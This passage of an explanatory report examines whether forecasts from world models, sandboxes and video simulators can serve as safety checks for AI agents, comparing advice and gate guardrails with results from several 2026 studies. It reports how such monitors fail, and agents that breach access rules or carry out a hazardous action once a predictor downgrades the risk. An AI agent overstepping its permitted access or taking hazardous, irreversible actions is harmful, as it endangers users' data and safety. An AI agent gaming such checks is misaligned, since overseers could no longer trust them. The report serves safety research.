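2. From recent records, a language model writes general rules, for example that making a tool fails unless a table is nearby.
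3. It translates the rules into short Python functions.
4. The system keeps a small set of functions that together correct as many wrong forecasts as possible.
5. When one of these functions applies to a later action, its verdict replaces the model's forecast.

They tested the system in Mars, a set of game worlds similar to Minecraft in which some game mechanics contradict what a model would expect. In one version, cows can shoot arrows at the player. After several rounds of learning, the learned rules corrected 92.3% of a set of the language model's wrong forecasts, and the agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. Recorded outcomes can therefore correct a base model's wrong expectations without changing the model. However, the 92.3% covers only wrong forecasts, so it doesn't measure how many correct ones the rules overturned.

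The method's reward fell from 9.5 in the unmodified game to 1.3 when the terrain, survival rules and crafting requirements all changed. A more serious limitation for irreversible actions is that the system learns that an action fails by observing the failure. It can't learn from its own experience that a deletion is disastrous until the data is gone, so it would need records of someone else's accident or an environment where mistakes do no harm.

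### Running the action on a copy

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system where an agent can run a command and inspect the result. The forecast comes from running the command there, so it doesn't depend on whether any language model expected the outcome.

On the WebArena test websites, trying out actions helped an agent only slightly more than predicting their results with a learned model. Chae and colleagues compared their agent, which used learned predictions, with an earlier one that tried actions on the site and backtracked. Trying actions raised the earlier agent's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%, while learned predictions raised their agent's rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. Their agent was also about five times as fast, taking 140 seconds per task instead of 748. Speed matters less for a database deletion, since an administrator can often spend ten minutes testing it.

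A simulator has to behave like the real system in the respects that matter. Ni and colleagues checked their Diplomacy program by replaying 33,279 recorded games, of which it reproduced 99.7% exactly. A company could similarly test its sandbox by rerunning old commands and comparing the results with its logs. This is harder than checking a board game, because the sandbox may leave out a connection that nobody thought of. In the PocketOS accident, the backups were on the same volume as the data, so a sandbox that kept them separately would have made the deletion look harmless.

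Building a faithful copy takes work, so developers may ask a language model to write the simulator. Li and colleagues' later survey of text predictors describes a process in which the model writes a program that represents the environment, another program runs it, and any error messages go back to the model so it can fix the code. The resulting forecasts are consistent and repeatable. But if the model treats the documentation page as correct, it will write a function that copies every snapshot to the archive each night. The simulator will then run without errors and show a full archive every time.

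If the planner's own model writes that function, the forecast has the model's blind spot even though it comes from running code. A false assumption usually doesn't make a program crash, so error messages are unlikely to reveal it. However, a person can read the assumption in a particular line of code and question it. In WALL-E 2.0, a language model also writes the rules, but the system keeps only those that correct forecasts shown to be wrong by real outcomes. A simulator written by a language model needs a similar comparison with real outcomes.

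### Video simulators for robots

Robotics researchers have compared simulated and real outcomes more directly than most other researchers. They test policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Real trials are slow and can be dangerous, so some teams have trained video generators to show what a robot's planned movements would do.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned the company's Veo 2 video model on robot recordings. Given a picture of the scene and the robot's next positions, the model generates eight seconds of video from four camera angles. The team tested eight versions of a Gemini-based policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into a box. People judged whether each generated video showed a success. For comparison, the team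 used more than 1,600 real trials, including tests in altered scenes.

The simulator ranked the policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. For the best policy, it predicted that stray toys on the table would lower the success rate a little, a different background would lower it more, and an unfamiliar object would lower it the most. Real trials confirmed this order, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

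The most relevant result for a safety check came from scenes with hazards. In one simulation, a robot told to grab a red block quickly also touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved as it had in the simulated videos. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many dangerous actions the simulator would have missed.

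A simulator can match a policy's real success rate while wrongly forecasting many individual attempts. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 trials and the simulator predicts success only in the other 50. Both rates are 50%, but every forecast is wrong. Checking a particular action requires a correct forecast for that action.

Other video predictors make the more dangerous error of predicting success when the robot would fail. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), earlier models often show a robot completing a grasp that really failed. The line that best fits those models' results implies that a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time, so the error is largest for weak policies, where a warning is most needed. Further training on alternative actions cut the average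 error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional physics simulator instead of real robots. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used real robots, and both video models it compared made tasks look easier than they were.

The likely cause is the training data. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, point out that most such models learn from successful human demonstrations, so their training data contains few failures. They had a robot play with objects on its own, following varied instructions from another AI model. Compared with six hours of human demonstrations, six hours of this play data reduced the visual error in forecasts by 18% for missed grasps but only 2% for successful ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a predictor that also models failures. Across six policies, with 90 sessions each, its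 estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

These results may not hold for new policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Google DeepMind's ordinary tests used scenes similar to those in the training data of both the policies and the simulator. The policies and the simulator have different base models, but they weren't entirely separate, because Gemini models also wrote the captions for Veo's original training videos.

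### Forecasts for the snapshot plan

A predictor trained on the company's own logs, including two years of failed nightly jobs, may learn that copies no longer reach the archive, even if it has the same base model as the planner. This evidence could be missing if the planner gathered the records, because an agent that trusts the documentation has little reason to open the archive or try a restore. Its logs would contain many deletions and no sign of a problem.

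The next state after a deletion also looks harmless, because it is a message that the snapshots are gone and storage use has fallen. A predictor could forecast this message word for word and still miss the harm, which appears only when someone needs an old copy. Suppose people later tried to restore the data after 20 of 2,000 logged deletions, and 5 of those restores failed. The logs would show harm after 0.25% of deletions, although a quarter of the attempted restores failed. The other 1,980 deletions would look safe only because nobody tried to restore the data.

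The developer also has to decide what the predictor sees. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a real system's state may not fit in one prompt, so a fixed summary can omit the evidence needed to predict the outcome. Here the summary might include the database settings and the documentation page but leave out the backup job's error log. Even a well-trained predictor would then have to guess what is in the archive.

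A single forecast can hide such a guess. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, compare this to a driver who imagines a safe lane change without knowing whether there is a car in the blind spot. They let agents query a predictor for what was known about the current state as well as for the effects of an action, and this improved the agents' results in text games. The predictors kept hand-built records of where each object could still be, which would be much harder to maintain for a company's systems. But even a simple record of when someone last looked inside the archive would show that the forecast rests on an assumption.

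Kumar and colleagues note that the rules in WALL-E check only whether an action is valid. Those rules would therefore allow the deletion unless someone added a rule requiring the archive to be inspected first.

A sandbox would reveal the mistake only if its archive matched the real one. If the developer or a language model filled the test archive according to the documentation, the agent could delete the snapshots, restore them from the archive and conclude that the plan was safe. If the sandbox had read-only access to the real archive, the restore would fail and expose the mistake, even if the planner's own model had written the test.

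## Changing the predictor in a safety guardrail

A developer can connect a forecast to the decision as advice or as a gate. With advice, the planner may consult the predictor, but it decides for itself whether to change the action. With a gate, a program checks each proposed action, blocks it if the forecast risk is too high, and sends it back to the planner for revision. The predictor then checks the revised action as well. In symbols:

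advice: a′ = π(x, a, r̂)

gate: b = G(r̂)

Here x is the context, a is the proposed action, and r̂ is the forecast of that action's risk. With advice, the planner π reads the forecast and chooses the final action a′. With a gate, a fixed rule G decides whether to admit or block the proposed action, and b is that decision.

The choice matters when the planner has a blind spot. If the storage agent is confident that the archive holds the old snapshots, it is unlikely to request a forecast and may ignore a warning that contradicts the documentation. A gate can still block the deletion if the predictor forecasts the loss.

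### One model in both roles

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in two environments, with predictions used as advice, as a gate or not at all. HarnessAudit tests agents on digital workflows in which they may use only certain tools, records and information channels. IS-Bench tests them on household chores with hazards, such as pouring water near a power strip. By default, the same model was both planner and predictor. The table gives safety adherence scores for the digital workflows, with 100 meaning no recorded violations.

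| Planner and predictor | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 |

The gate raised adherence for all four models, while advice raised it for two and lowered it for two. The gate reduced task completion by 8.4 points for GLM, 4.7 for GPT and 1.2 for Qwen, and barely changed it for Gemini. In the household tasks, only Gemini completed more tasks safely with the gate (33%, up from 20%). The other three did slightly or clearly worse.

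Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in the household tasks, yet it completed 22.0% of them safely when advice was available and 27.5% when it wasn't. A gap of 5.5 points can therefore appear even when the planner receives no forecasts.

In the digital workflows, Qwen consulted the predictor at least once in 47% of its runs. In 95% of cases, its next action differed from the one it had submitted, so the planner was clearly responding to the advice. But Zhao and colleagues report that the rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 12.5%.

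Advice can also make a planner more confident in a mistake. In one run, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violations and gave a risk of zero. The agent cited that score and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) similarly found that agents that use tools did worse with persistently misleading feedback than with none, though they could recover if accurate evidence arrived later.

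### Gemini and DeepSeek as predictors

Zhao and colleagues then kept Qwen3.5-27B as the planner and replaced only the predictor. Each replacement has its own baseline without prediction, so the changes from baseline are more informative than the final scores. The first row repeats the shared-model result.

| Predictor | No prediction | Advice | Gate | Change with advice | Change with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
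| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | −3.41 | +8.29 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.79 | 72.89 | 81.52 | −5.90 | +2.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.40 | 72.62 | 81.11 | −4.78 | +3.71 |

Replacing Qwen with Gemini or DeepSeek as the predictor did not help. Advice lowered adherence with all three predictors, and the gate raised it most when Qwen checked its own actions. Qwen's gate also had a similar or smaller effect on task completion, which fell by 1.2 points with Qwen, 1.1 with Gemini and 2.5 with DeepSeek.

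This is the most direct comparison of a shared predictor with outside ones in a working guardrail, and its result is evidence against using an independent one. But the comparison is small, and the baselines differ by two points even though they used the same planner and no predictor. The three predictors may also differ in how well they recognize violations and how readily they block an action, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model.

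HarnessAudit penalizes an agent for crossing boundaries that its rules define, and the predictor receives those rules as a separate input. Much of the gate's benefit may come from having some model compare the action with the rules, which any capable model can do. That comparison wouldn't reveal a false belief about an archive, because no rule in the prompt contradicts it. The adherence score combines all violations, so it can't show whether Gemini or DeepSeek caught errors that Qwen could not detect.

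### Corrupted forecasts

Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts in five ways to test whether the planner used their content. In four versions, they deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, or replaced it with filler of similar length. The gate still used the original verdict on whether the action was risky. In the fifth version, they also reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions forecast to be safe and admitted those forecast to be risky. A further test replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox. The table shows some results for Qwen3.5-27B.

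| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation, original verdict | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed gate had the best safety score because it blocked the agent at almost every step, so the agent had few chances to break a rule. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, reversing the verdicts produced a perfect adherence score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

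A reversed gate, which blocks the actions the predictor passes and allows the ones it flags, can look misleadingly safer than a normal gate. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and never revises a blocked one. The predictor passes 30 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 95 of the harmless ones. A normal gate then lets through 30 harmful actions, while a reversed gate lets through the 20 that the predictor correctly flagged. The reversed gate looks safer only because it also blocks 855 of the 950 harmless actions. In general, if the predictor misses a share m of the harmful actions, a normal gate lets through that share and a reversed gate lets through 1 − m, so the reversed gate does less harm whenever m is more than half.

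The gains in the other four versions have a different cause. Those gates still had the original verdicts, so they could block the right actions for the right reasons. The results suggest that the planner didn't need a sensible explanation to revise, but they don't show that the forecasts were useless. Deleting, replacing or garbling the explanation raised adherence for GLM but lowered it for Gemini.

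A gate also makes the planner try again, and a second attempt can correct a lapse even if the feedback is nonsense. So adherence can rise because the agent does less or because it reconsiders its actions, even if the predictor has no information that the planner lacks. To show that a gate catches blind spots, researchers would have to identify harmful actions that the planner still rates as safe after rechecking them, then count how many the gate blocks. They would also need a control gate that blocks the same number of actions at random. In the snapshot case, a random block might only lead the agent to delete the same files in smaller batches.

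The sandbox results are more informative about the forecasts themselves. For Qwen and GLM, true results from the sandbox gave about the same adherence as the models' own forecasts. For Gemini, true results raised adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly raised task completion, so its forecasts were probably missing violations that a trial run would have exposed. Violations remained for all three models even with the sandbox, partly because it tests one action at a time and the planner can still go wrong later.

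Training can make a guard depend more on the content of its forecasts. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to forecast how an agent's run would continue and then judge whether the run was safe. Forecasts were rewarded both for matching the real continuation and for leading to correct judgements. On LPS-Bench, which tests long computer tasks, 7.5% of the unsafe cases succeeded with this guard. The figure rose to 16.3% when the guard judged without its forecast and fell to 5.3% when it received a true summary of what came next. Removing the forecast may have hurt partly because the guard had been trained to judge with one. But the improvement with true summaries suggests that accuracy mattered, as it did for the scorers in Chen and Chen's tests with placebo notes.

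### Risks several steps ahead

The sandbox and the gate both mainly assess the next action, but some harm appears only later. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave seven predictors the start of recorded runs and had them forecast whether a particular later action would be risky. The forecasts extended up to six actions ahead in the digital workflows and three in the household tasks.

Because most actions were harmless, overall accuracy hid many of the missed risks. Several predictors recognized a much smaller share of risky actions after the first step, even when their accuracy barely changed. For Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows, this share was lower at every later step than at the first, whichever method and set of rules it used. The decline wasn't steady for every model. Qwen-AgentWorld, the predictor trained on recorded interactions, declined comparatively little when it judged a later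 action directly. Even perfect knowledge of the environment wouldn't remove every error, because these forecasts also depend on the planner's next moves.

Forecasts can also change during a run. In one household task, the gate blocked an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip, and the predictor recommended switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor still mentioned the live strip but now described the hazard as manageable, with a risk of 0.45. That was below the 0.7 threshold, so the gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

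### Stronger and weaker predictors

Zhao and colleagues based their gate on the kind that Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) designed in *SAFEPRED*. The predictor receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules and up to seven earlier steps. In a single response, it forecasts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the task later, then lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is above the threshold, the planner gets an explanation and suggestions and revises the action and its overall plan.

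In one example, an agent was about to run a script that required an administrator's password. The predictor forecast that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt. After the gate blocked the action, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user. The planner could probably have worked out that guessing a password was a bad idea, so its mistake looks like a lapse.

Chen and colleagues tested six predictors with GPT-4o as the planner on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark. GPT-4o complied with the safety rules in 87 tasks without a guardrail and in 92 to 99 with one, depending on the predictor. Task completion varied more. GPT-4o completed 22 tasks without a guardrail and 19 to 38 with one, including 35 with the strong Qwen3-Max as predictor. Chen and colleagues attribute the worst results to smaller open models that mistook reasonable exploration for danger.

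This comparison complements the one by Zhao and colleagues. Every predictor came from a different model family than GPT-4o, so the differences among them reflect capability and other traits of the models. Coming from a different family was not enough for good results. However, the study had no run in which GPT-4o checked itself, so it can't show what independence added.

The evidence about delayed harm is thin. Of the 100 tasks, 44 involved long-term risks such as insecure code, and GPT-4o complied with the rules in 41 of them without the guardrail. The gate with Qwen3-Max raised that to 44. Chen and colleagues report a 35% completion rate on these tasks, but their other totals imply 11 of 44, or 25%, one task more than without the guardrail.

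A smaller predictor, SafePred-8B, was made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 1,500 forecasts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. With it, GPT-4o complied in 94 tasks and completed 23, so SafePred-8B fell well short of Qwen3-Max. The training forecasts and the test tasks both came from OS-Harm, so the test is weak evidence of how SafePred-8B would do on unfamiliar tasks. With Qwen3-Max as the planner, SafePred-8B could also repeat mistakes it had learned from Qwen3-Max's forecasts.

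An outside test was less favourable to SafePred. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran it as a gate for GPT-5.1 on 100 cases with simulated tools. Unsafe cases that ended safely rose from 9 to 20 of 48, but harmless tasks completed fell from 49 to 35 of 52. Their own guardrail reached 35 safe outcomes and 47 completed tasks. It uses a small network that keeps a running summary of the agent's steps, predicts the next state as a list of numbers, and estimates risk from that prediction. They trained the network on labelled agent runs, on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

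In a separate test, Lin and colleagues had their guardrail score the current state instead of the predicted one. The guardrail detected about as many unsafe runs (76%, compared with 77%), but false alarms on safe runs rose from 10% to 25%. A forecast can therefore be useful mainly for avoiding unnecessary blocks. Lin and colleagues were testing their own design against a competitor's, so the size of their design's advantage needs confirmation.

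### The cost of checking

Gates built on language models use many tokens because the predictor rereads the history and rules at every check and the planner has to redo blocked actions. In the digital workflows, Zhao and colleagues recorded an average of about 135,000 tokens per task without prediction, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate. In the household tasks, the gate roughly tripled token use, from 45,000 to 141,000.

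Adding SafePred with Qwen3-Max raised token use per task from 133,000 to 248,000 and average time from 79 to 233 seconds. Switching to SafePred-8B reduced both by only about a tenth. By contrast, DreamGuard's small network took about 25 milliseconds per check. A developer could avoid most of the extra tokens and time a language-model gate requires by using it only for actions that are hard to undo, but someone must then decide in advance which actions those are.

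### Asking for confirmation

Even an independent predictor can repeat the planner's mistake if the planner writes the question. Qian and colleagues saw this when they gave agents a video generator, Wan2.1, to help answer questions about images. An agent would often form a guess and then ask for a simulation to confirm it. This helped rule out some wrong answers. But when the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible picture that fitted the request, which made the agent more confident in its wrong guess.

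The mistake reached the generator through the request, and the generator was a separate model with its own training, so the mistake could spread without a shared base model. This finding comes from sorting agents' successes and failures into categories, mostly with GPT-4o's help, so it shows a recurring pattern but doesn't measure how much harm confirmation requests cause. Across all the image questions, simulation helped about as often as it hurt.

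Qian and colleagues suggest that the agent should instead propose several possibilities, simulate each one, and compare the results with what it can observe. For the snapshot plan, asking the predictor to "Confirm that the archive will keep the old data" encourages it to agree. It would be better to ask what the archive would contain if the nightly job were running, what it would contain if the job had stopped, and how to tell the two apart. The answer would point to a check someone can carry out, such as looking for last night's copy.

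Requiring more simulation is not a solution by itself. When Qian and colleagues made agents simulate each action in an exact copy of their environment before taking it, all nine models completed fewer tasks than they did with no simulator. GPT-5's average success rate fell from 47% to 38%. Simulated actions counted towards a limit of 15 turns, which probably explains part of the drop. A gate whose simulations don't count towards the planner's turn limit would avoid that problem.
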